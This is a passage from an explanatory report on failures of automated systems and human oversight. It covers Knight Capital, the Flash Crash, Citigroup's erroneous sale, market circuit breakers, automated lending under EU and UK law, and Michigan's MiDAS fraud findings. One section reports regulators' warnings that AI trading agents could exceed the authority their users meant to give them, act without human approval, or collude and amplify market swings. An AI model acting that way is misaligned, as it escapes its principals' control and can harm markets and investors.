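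The new code also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. This was safe only if every server had the new code. Knight began installing it on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it cost anything.

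When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran an old function called Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account collected positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly identify the source of the buildup. Their monitoring tool gave no alerts and did not display the limits on positions. When trading was heavy, it also fell behind and its figures became inaccurate.

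The technology team looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. If incoming orders were spread evenly across the eight servers, the share that went wrong rose from one in eight to all.

Restoring the previous version was a mistake because that version contained the fault. The mistake was understandable, since something had broken just after an update and rolling back is often the safest response.

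By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. It lost $460 million on these positions.

### What an earlier stop would have saved

Knight lost an average of about $10.2 million per minute. The table below shows its estimated losses if something had stopped the router earlier, under two simple assumptions.

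| Router stops after | Loss at a constant rate | Saving | Loss if it grows with the square of time | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million | $0.2 million | $460 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million | $6 million | $454 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $307 million | $51 million | $409 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $460 million | None | $460 million | None |

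The constant rate probably overstates the early losses. The failed repair made the fault worse partway through, and a large position costs more per share to sell than a small one because selling moves the price. If the position grows steadily and the cost per share grows in proportion to it, the total loss grows with the square of the time. Neither this estimate nor the constant-rate one is exact, but under either, a stop after 15 minutes would have saved Knight at least $300 million.

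An automatic limit could have stopped the orders much sooner. Knight had assigned a $2 million limit to the account where the positions were building up, but had not connected it to any system that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Even if the account's other business had required a limit of $100 million, the positions would have reached it in about 40 seconds.

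Knight had people on duty throughout, but they were not an effective checkpoint because they had poor information and very little time. Their authority was also unclear because, according to the SEC, Knight gave its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They could have helped most by switching off the router before looking for the cause.

Knight lacked a check before the market opened and an automatic stop afterwards. A larger team would probably not have helped much at 9:31. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Either a second technician or a short script comparing the code on all eight servers could have done this, so the missing checkpoint did not have to be human.

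Knight had also had a warning from an earlier, smaller loss. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to generate real prices on Monday morning, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could also send mistaken orders. It already knew how to build automatic shutdowns, because one trading group had them for some of its strategies.

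### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

Two years before Knight's failure, an automatic stop had performed much better. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), a study of trading records from that day, quotes the official account by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

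At 2:32 p.m. in New York, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how little time had passed. When trading sped up, the algorithm sold faster, even if falling prices had caused the extra trading. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, an average of 2,700 a minute.

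According to the regulators' joint report, the same company had once before sold 75,000 contracts in a day, using a mix of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time, and that sale took more than five hours. A trader would know without being told to slow down when buyers disappear, but the algorithm used in the later sale had no such rule.

By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number that morning. The head of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, told the Senate that the price had just fallen 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second, and that the exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds (Duffy, 2010).

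The software, Stop Logic, guards against cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. When one executes, it can push the price down to the level that triggers the next, and so on. If such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six points, the exchange's computer stops matching orders for five seconds, though traders can still enter, change or cancel them. The exchange then reopens as it does at the start of each day, with an auction that sets a single price from all the waiting orders.

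Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price rose by 40 points in the next three minutes. The timing suggests that the pause caused the recovery, though one event can't prove it. A committee advising the two regulators concluded that the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

Five seconds is also too short for most people to assess a falling market and act. Many of the buy orders behind the E-mini's recovery probably came from other programs, so the pause may have worked mainly by giving programs time to respond to one another.

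Individual shares had no such pause that applied to everyone. According to the joint report, many firms' trading programs stopped, as designed, when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. Each stop protected the firm that used it, but together the stops removed many buyers from the market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Most prices had returned to normal by 3:08. The exchanges later cancelled the trades made at those extreme prices, so some of the worst results, unlike a pedestrian's death, could be reversed.

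### Limits, price bands, halts and stop functions

Regulators have since required or strengthened several kinds of automatic stop. Some apply to a single firm and others to a whole market.

| Control | What triggers it | What it does | How trading restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order or a firm's total exposure is too large, or a price looks wrong | Rejects the order | Someone corrects the order or changes the limit |
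| Price band (US shares) | A share moves too far from its average price over the past five minutes; 5% for most large companies | Prevents trades outside the band, and pauses the share for five minutes if it stays at the edge for 15 seconds | The exchange holds an auction |
| Market-wide halt (US shares) | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | Stops all trading for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day after a 20% fall | The exchanges reopen after the set time |
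| Execution throttle (EU) | A strategy repeats more than a set number of times | Disables the trading system | A designated member of staff turns it back on |
| Stop function (EU) | The firm decides to use it | Cancels some or all of the firm's waiting orders at once | The firm decides |

The market-wide halt in force in 2010 required a 10% fall and did not trigger during the Flash Crash. Lower thresholds, adopted later, stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each halt lasted fifteen minutes, which gave investors time to read the news and telephone each other, as a five-second pause would not.

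The SEC adopted its rule on pre-trade limits, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. A broker must reject orders that would exceed its own or its customer's credit or capital limits, and orders that seem to be duplicates or have an unreasonable price or size. The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions, and its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

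The rule had been fully in force for eight months when Knight's router failed. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it, but they had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have exposed the fault almost immediately, since each customer order was producing nearly 19,000 trades on average. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

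The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading firms, which have applied since 2018, require both a throttle and a stop function. The throttle suits a fault like Power Peg because it is triggered by repetition and works without anyone noticing the fault. The stop function is faster than cancelling thousands of orders by hand, but somebody has to realise it is needed. It also does not reverse trades the firm has already made.

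All these controls depend on people choosing sensible thresholds in advance. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage industry's own regulator, lists firms' common mistakes. Some firms set limits that make no sense for their business, some exclude certain kinds of order from the checks, and some raise a limit temporarily without making sure it comes back down.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022: a mistake that passed the warnings

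In the Citigroup case, a person made the original mistake and automatic controls blocked most of the resulting order. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority traces the order almost second by second.

A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The order screen had one box for the value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

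The trader checked the field that should have shown this total. But the price feed was unavailable, so the software substituted a price of minus one. It multiplied this by 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, 65 of them were hard blocks. The trader dismissed all the others with one click. The soft block on the order's total value could not display a figure because of the missing price. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation window that did show the value of what remained, about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

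| Stage | Value of the sale |
|---|---|
| Intended | $58 million |
| Entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | $163 billion |
| Actually sold | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup sold only about 0.3% of the mistaken order. The hard blocks removed more than half of it, and the VWAP algorithm was spreading the rest over the day. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

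The trader also discovered the mistake, by looking at a separate risk screen at 9:07, about ten minutes after the selling began. It showed that the desk stood to gain from a fall in share prices, with an exposure of $800 million and growing. It should have shown an exposure of about $1.1 billion in the other direction. The trader went back to the order and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10:30.

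The Citigroup team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and a desk that usually handled outside clients was covering for it. In the first six seconds, 284 alerts about unusually large orders appeared on that desk's screen. The desk did not escalate them, and when the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why. Another monitoring team had software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

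The monitors had hundreds of alerts, but the trader knew what the position was supposed to be. Someone who misses her own typing errors can still be the best person to catch a wrong result, provided she sees it in a form she can compare with what she intended.

Having a program create the order directly from the client's request might have prevented this error, because no trader would have been there to confuse two boxes on a screen. But the program would have needed the same missing price, and if it had also used minus one, it could have made a different mistake. Detecting wrong results was also the trader's job, so the program would have needed another check to do that.

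The FCA preferred a simpler remedy, a hard block on the total value of an order, which would have cancelled the whole order before any of it reached the market. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 had set it at $4 billion. The London desk got the same block eleven days after the mistake. Citigroup also corrected a control that suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. The bank had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, because of the pandemic, and never reviewed it.

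The two British regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* links the Nordic part of the 2022 crash to a review of pre-trade controls by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. ESMA (2026) published a briefing in February to make national supervision of such controls more consistent. The briefing is not binding, but the law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises companies to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

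The briefing also treats trading as algorithmic if a computer sets any parameter of an order other than its routing, even when people intervene in the process, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. A firm therefore cannot avoid the rules just by having a person approve each order.

### AI trading agents and shared models

Power Peg could only repeat one simple action, but regulators are now considering AI agents that can plan and carry out a series of actions without fixed rules. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* warns that such agents may act without human validation and approval, and that they lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. An agent might also exceed the authority its user meant to give it.

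The Bank of England has focused on what many agents might do at once. In June 2026 its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said that trading agents could amplify market swings if they reacted in unison, and that they might require new regulation (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). The Bank was also exploring "kill switches" for trading (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026). In November, its Financial Policy Committee examined how agents at different institutions might affect markets if they responded to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

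Limits on individual firms do little to prevent many firms from selling at once. Suppose 50 firms, each with a limit of $100 million, use agents built on the same AI model. If a piece of news leads every agent to sell $90 million of the same shares, no firm breaches its limit, but together they sell $4.5 billion, more than the mutual fund company set out to sell in 2010. Only a control that covers the whole market, such as a price band or a halt, would respond to the total.

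A halt may also work less well in these conditions. The five-second pause in 2010 succeeded because enough buyers came back. If most potential buyers use the same model as the sellers, they may reach the same conclusion again when trading resumes. A longer halt would give people and different models time to enter the market, though people who have left trading to agents for years may be slow to do so.

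Switching off the agents is also risky, because some of them will be buying. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. An emergency switch that turned off every agent built on a faulty model could recreate the conditions of 2010, when firms' separate stops left some shares with hardly any buyers. Regulators would probably need to halt the affected markets at the same time.

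Trading agents are only one of financial regulators' concerns about AI. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports warnings from three bodies that cite high share valuations, borrowing by small investors and weak cybersecurity. The Bank's warnings about agents are largely forecasts, and most evidence on how trading faults unfold still comes from older, simpler software.

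### Finding the cause and restarting

An automatic stop can halt a fault much faster than a human supervisor can. In the time-to-stop model, it cuts the wait from minutes to seconds or less. But it does not find the cause of the fault or establish that trading can safely resume. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the pause in the E-mini lasted five seconds, while the regulators' staff published their findings nearly five months later, on 30 September 2010.

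An exchange can restart without knowing the cause because the auction tests whether the market has recovered. If enough buyers have returned, the auction produces a reasonable price. Otherwise, the exchange can extend the pause. Knight's router had no equivalent test. If a limit had stopped it in the first second, the staff might well have removed the new code from the seven good servers, as they actually did, and then restarted with Power Peg active on all eight.

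With the limit still in place, however, the router would have stopped again almost at once. Knight lost an average of about $170,000 per second of trading, so the staff could have made several wrong guesses and still lost less than the firm lost in one minute that morning. An automatic stop greatly reduces the loss from a wrong guess, though it does not make people better at diagnosis.

Other software may take over some of the diagnosis. An AI agent with access to the 97 emails and the eight servers might well have found the mismatch before the market opened. It could also have tested a repair by sending one small order and checking that the router stopped once the order was filled. The firm would still have to decide how much of its capital to risk on the agent's answer, and what to do with the shares it had already bought by mistake.

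After the EU's throttle stops a trading system, a designated member of staff restarts it, but that person needs to know why it stopped. At Citigroup, the desk covering for the absent team had the authority to resume trading in shares that the price control had suspended. The desk's staff did not know that their firm had been selling until a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the order.

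## Credit decisions made without a human reviewer

When a lender's software wrongly refuses a loan, most of the harm falls on the applicant and the lender may never find out, whereas a broker whose software goes wrong loses its own money and soon notices. Some lenders have nevertheless removed people from nearly all of their decisions, and European lawmakers have written rules specifically for decisions made with no person involved.

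### One application from start to finish

Suppose a woman applies online for an $8,000 loan. She enters her income, rent and job, and the lender's software fetches her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments. A statistical model uses this information to calculate a score, which estimates how likely she is to default. A score of 12% means that about 12 in 100 similar past borrowers failed to repay.

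The software then compares her score with a cut-off. If the lender earns 15 cents on each dollar that borrowers repay and loses 60 cents on each dollar it lends to someone who defaults, a loan with default probability *p* earns an average of 0.15(1 − *p*) − 0.60*p* per dollar. This falls to zero at *p* = 0.2, so the software offers loans to applicants whose default probability is below 20% and refuses those above it. The process can take less than a minute.

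If the bureau has put another woman's unpaid phone bill in her file, her score rises from 12% to 24% and the software refuses her. An underwriter, the employee who traditionally decides on loans, might have asked about the bill, or might have refused her just as quickly. The lender's notice gives an unpaid account as the reason. She knows she was never that phone company's customer, so she disputes the entry and the bureau corrects it. She applies again a month later, by which time the leak in her ceiling has worsened.

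Like the Citigroup trader who knew what his desk's position should have been, the applicant is the person most likely to recognise the mistake. But she learns of it only after the lender refuses her credit, and she can't overrule the decision.

### How many loans no human sees

Upstart is an American company whose software assesses borrowers for banks and investors. In the first half of 2026, 91% of its loans needed no human, down slightly from 92% a year earlier, according to its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly report to the SEC. Upstart sells automation, so other lenders' shares may be much lower.

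The figure also leaves out everyone who did not get a loan. In the same six months, about 19 of every 100 people who asked Upstart for a rate borrowed, about 17 of them without any Upstart employee taking part. The software turned down some of the other 81, and the rest didn't like the offer or gave up. A refusal requires less paperwork than a loan, so software may well handle an even larger share of refusals, but the filing doesn't count them.

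Home loans have been slower to automate. PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* reports that Upstart automatically approved under 1% of its home-equity credit lines in June 2025 and 20% in October. By early 2026, Upstart had fully automated more than a quarter of its home loans, according to the company's *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Upstart counts a home or car loan as automated if no employee is involved up to approval, but some local laws and outside parties still require a person to act before the borrower gets the money.

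### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to any decision "based solely on automated processing" that changes their legal position or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract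 or on consent must at least let the applicant put their case to a human and contest the decision.

In practice, Article 22 lets many lenders remove the underwriter who approves every loan, as long as they provide a person for applicants who ask for one after the decision.

The word "solely", read literally, also excludes decisions in which an employee just glances at each refusal and clicks "confirm". The applicant then loses the right to a proper review, which she would have had if nobody had looked. EU data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidance they adopted in 2018, under which a reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision.

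### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores consumers for banks and other businesses. A bank refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

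If the CJEU had accepted SCHUFA's claim that it had decided nothing, neither SCHUFA nor the bank would have owed OQ a full explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had produced the score, but the bank would have been the only decision-maker, and banks generally don't know how SCHUFA weighs the factors.

The judges ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. They relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, human involvement at the bank made no difference because the staff were following the score.

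The ruling makes it much harder to disguise an automated decision by adding a nominal reviewer. A regulator can compare scores with outcomes instead of guessing how carefully a bank clerk reviewed each case. The comparison, like any high approval rate, can't show whether the clerk was thinking. This hardly mattered for OQ, because the score would have settled the outcome either way and she would have needed to know what went into it.

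The judges did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the score counts as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behaved, so a scoring company whose customers overrule its scores more often might fall outside the ruling. For organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS suggests the simpler approach of presuming that the system decides by itself and building the oversight accordingly.

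### Dun & Bradstreet: what an explanation must contain

The second ruling arose after an Austrian operator refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing too poor. But her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a legal blog. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the decision, and another court then asked the CJEU what would count as such information.

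The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the ruling, explains that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It might tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, since hardly anyone could make sense of it. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

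For the woman with the leaking roof, a useful explanation would be "without the unpaid phone bill, your score would have been 12%", because it identifies the false entry and shows that the entry decided the case. Applicants receive such an explanation only if they ask for it. It gives them some of the information that an underwriter used to have, but not the underwriter's power to stop the refusal.

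### Britain's test and the EU's unfinished reform

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a decision with only a nominal reviewer still counts as solely automated. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which includes credit scoring. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets ministers make regulations on this.

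The Act also drops the general ban on fully automated decisions when they don't use sensitive data such as health records. A British lender can now automate its refusals on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, provided it tells applicants about the decisions, hears their objections and offers human intervention. This weakens the protection against automated decisions, but it probably also reduces the number of reviewers who confirm decisions without examining them, because lenders have less reason to employ them.

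The European Commission proposed a similar loosening in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. Under the proposal, a lender could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. This would settle a question about the present text, under which a strict judge might conclude that automation is never "necessary" because a lender can nearly always hire an underwriter.

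AK Europa (2026), which represents the Austrian Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, made a similar criticism. The member states also seem to have been unenthusiastic. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that their first compromise text appeared to omit the change to Article 22.

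The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package's privacy rules, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The existing Article 22 stays in force until the two sides agree.

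### American notices

U.S. federal law applies the same rules to credit decisions whether or not a human reviews them. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must normally notify her within 30 days of receiving the completed application. It must give the specific main reasons or tell her she can ask for them. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the bureau, and she can then get a free copy and dispute any errors.

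These duties are the same whether an underwriter, a computer or both made the decision, so adding a nominal reviewer does not reduce them. But an applicant who has corrected her file has no general federal right to make a person at the lender reconsider. She can apply again, though the same software will probably decide the new application.

| Rule | What triggers it | Effect of adding a nominal reviewer | What the applicant can demand |
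|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22, read literally | No human takes part in the decision | Removes the protection | Human intervention and an explanation |
| Article 22 after the SCHUFA ruling | The lender draws strongly on an automated score | None, if the reviewer nearly always follows the score | The same, with the scoring company also responsible |
| UK Act of 2025 | No human is meaningfully involved | None | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest |
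| US federal notice rules | A lender refuses credit | None | Reasons and correction of the credit file |

### The car-loan experiment

All these rules assume that applicants may want a human reviewer. An American finance company ran a large test of a separate question, whether human underwriters make better decisions. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams analysed the results for a sample of 140,000 car loans.

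The company buys loans from car dealers. A dealer sends a customer's application to several lenders, each of which decides whether to bid and at what price, and the dealer picks the best bid. At the end of 2012 the company introduced software that could do an underwriter's whole job. It then assigned each application at random, with equal chances, to the software or to a human. The two groups of applicants should therefore have been alike, whereas people who choose an online lender may differ from those who go to a bank.

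The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that loans approved by software earned 10.2% more profit than those approved by humans and had a 6.8% lower default rate, both in relative terms. *Human vs. Machine*, a preliminary draft of the study (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), gives the underlying rates. About 235 of every 1,000 loans that humans approved ended in default, compared with about 219 for the software. Among loans that had ended, profit was 26.4% of the money invested for those approved by humans and about 28.9% for those approved by software.

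In the experiment, humans did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complex and risky ones. Many lenders would expect to use software for the routine cases and people for the difficult ones. In the draft, the software's profit advantage was about twice as large for applicants who combined a low credit score, heavy debts and a past bankruptcy.

Some of the gap came from the underwriters' pay. They earned a monthly commission and had to outbid up to ten rival lenders, so they had a reason to offer cheap loans to doubtful customers. The company restricted risky loans worth more than 125% of the car's value, and the underwriters' loans clustered just below that limit, where they were 6.4 times as likely as the software to accept a loan. Those loans were 40% more likely than the software's to default within three years. A better commission scheme might have removed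 part of this difference without any software.

The lender's gains did not always benefit borrowers. Interest rates set by the software were 0.44 percentage points higher on average, in a market where rates were already around 19%. The study also covers only loans that the company made, so it can't show whether the software or the underwriters turned away more people who would have repaid. The results come from a single lender to high-risk borrowers. In *Rise of the Machines*, a set of slides discussing the paper, Indarte (2021) asked how far they apply elsewhere.

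The experiment compared humans with software, and had no third group in which humans checked the software's decisions. It is good evidence that a lender can replace its underwriters and make fewer ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence about what a human reviewer would catch.

### Discretion and discrimination

An underwriter who can overrule a score can use facts that aren't in the file. At one car-loan company, dealers sometimes told underwriters things about a customer that helped her get credit. But the same freedom lets underwriters favour people they like, or approve loans to earn a commission.

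Some evidence suggests that automation reduces discrimination. Khoei's review of research on automated lending cites a 2024 study by Howell and colleagues of emergency loans to small American businesses during the pandemic. After traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms. Because the government guaranteed these loans, the banks did not have to predict who would repay. The result shows the benefit of removing staff from the process, but it doesn't establish that credit scores are fair. A model that learns from past lending can repeat old patterns of discrimination, and if it does, it applies them to every applicant.

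### Review on request and the people it misses

When a lender fully automates its credit decisions, its remaining reviewers no longer see every application, only those from people who complain. The reviewers may be as skilled as before, but they now see a very unusual sample of the lender's decisions.

Suppose a lender receives 5,000 applications a day and approves 40%. A change at a data supplier then makes the software record zero income for everyone paid through a certain payroll company. This affects 50 applicants a day, 20 of whom would otherwise have been approved. The approval rate falls to 39.6%. It normally varies by about 0.7 percentage points from day to day by chance, so an automatic stop set to catch a sudden drop would not trigger.

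If underwriters still read every application, they would see 50 strange files on the first day. One might show a nurse with twelve years in the same job and no income. An underwriter would probably ask about it, but might not if they were tired and had targets to meet.

When review happens only on request, the nurse gets a notice that her income is insufficient. If she assumes that the lender wants people who earn more, she has no reason to object. Suppose one in 50 of the wrongly refused asks for a review. The reviewer then sees and corrects one such case every two and a half days. If the reviewer needs three cases to suspect a common cause, a week or more will have passed. By then the software will have wrongly refused about 150 people, and only three of those refusals will have been reversed. Even then, the reviewer can get the fault fixed only if she can reach the engineers.

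Some people are also much less likely to complain than others. They may not know they can, may have trouble reading the notice, or may have been refused so often that another refusal seems normal. If one in 20 confident applicants asks for a review but only one in 200 of the others does, a fault that affects only the second group will take ten times as long to produce the same number of complaints. In the time-to-stop model, the human rate *b* therefore depends on who is harmed. A lender that repairs faults in order of complaints will fix those affecting confident applicants first.

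Some people harmed by an automated credit decision have no refusal to appeal. Someone whom the software wrongly charges 22% instead of 18% has received an offer, and may be pleased with it. Someone who gets a loan she can't afford has even less reason to complain at the time, although her default will eventually appear in the lender's records. A wrongful refusal never appears there, because the lender can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid. If nobody checks the model, it can keep wrongly refusing people for years while its default figures look excellent.

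One advantage of automation is that a fault is easier to correct once somebody finds it. The lender can rerun every application since the data supplier's change and write to everyone who should have had an offer. Having a hundred underwriters repeat a month's work would be impractical. Some applicants may already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate by the time the letters arrive.

To find such faults without waiting for complaints, a lender can have a reviewer check a random sample of refusals each week. It can also lend to a few applicants whom the software would refuse. In the roof-repair example, the lender could make 200 loans of $8,000 to randomly chosen people with scores of 22%, just above the cut-off. If the scores are right, about 44 will default and the trial will cost around $24,000. If only 20 default, the model overestimates the risk of lending to people like them.

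## Fraud findings without caseworkers: Michigan's unemployment system

From October 2013 to August 2015, the new computer system at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), made tens of thousands of fraud findings without any employee's involvement. Employees had some part in many others. Unlike a lender that wrongly refuses a loan, the agency demanded back money that people had often spent long before, and added a penalty of up to four times the amount. It later rechecked both kinds of findings, which allows a comparison of the same system with and without people.

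### From a mismatch to a wage seizure

*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes how the MiDAS system worked. MiDAS compared the benefits people had claimed with the wages their employers had reported and flagged cases where the two were inconsistent. The agency paid benefits by the week but often had wages only by the quarter, so it spread the wages evenly across the weeks.

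Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter and then loses her job. For the remaining seven weeks she truthfully reports no earnings and collects $362 a week. Her employer reports $7,800 for the quarter, which comes to $600 a week over 13 weeks. Based on that average, she appears to have hidden $600 in each of the seven weeks when she had no work.

MiDAS then sent a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages received it in their online account and had 10 days to answer, while those who received it by mail had 14. Many had stopped claiming benefits months or years before and had no reason to check their accounts. Teddy Broe, a plaintiff in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2022), told the agency that he had missed its messages because he no longer used his account.

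If the claimant did not answer, the system recorded that she had knowingly misled the agency. The form did not include a warning that silence would count as fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if she said that she had made an honest mistake. MiDAS had no way to assess intent, which distinguishes fraud from error.

A missing reply is weak evidence of fraud when most people have not seen the question. If, to use invented percentages, 20% of flagged claimants had committed fraud, and 80% of the guilty and 70% of the innocent failed to reply, the chance that a claimant who did not reply was guilty would be 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.56), or about 22%. That is only slightly higher than the 20% for all flagged claimants.

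With no caseworker, the claimant's answer was the only human action that could prevent a fraud finding. The claimant was a poor last checkpoint because she might not know about the accusation, had little information about it, and could not overrule the result.

MiDAS usually issued the fraud finding at night. It sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, along with a list of the sums due. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, it sent a demand for payment and then took the claimant's tax refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency seized part of the claimant's wages. The woman in the example would have to repay $2,534 in benefits and pay a $10,136 penalty.

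### What the staff did

In some cases an employee opened the file but the computer decided it. The system's records mark any step that MiDAS took by itself as "batch". An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings in the case of Kristen Mendyk, one of the five claimants. But the decisive steps were marked "batch", took a few seconds, and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

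When employees made the decision, they used the same logic trees as the automated system. These were the agency's written rules for reaching a finding based on a person's answer or failure to answer. Employees' names appear at nearly every step in Michelle Davison's file. The agency had sent her questionnaire to an old address, and when she called two months later to update her address, nobody sent the form again. The agency found that she had committed fraud, but she won her appeal in 2017.

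The companies that had helped build and manage MiDAS argued that claimants could not complain of an automated system if their files showed that people had worked on them. The judge disagreed, because the rules dictated the result whether a person or the computer applied them. An examiner who must find fraud whenever a form isn't returned is a reviewer in name only, because reading the file carefully can't change the result.

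### The state's review

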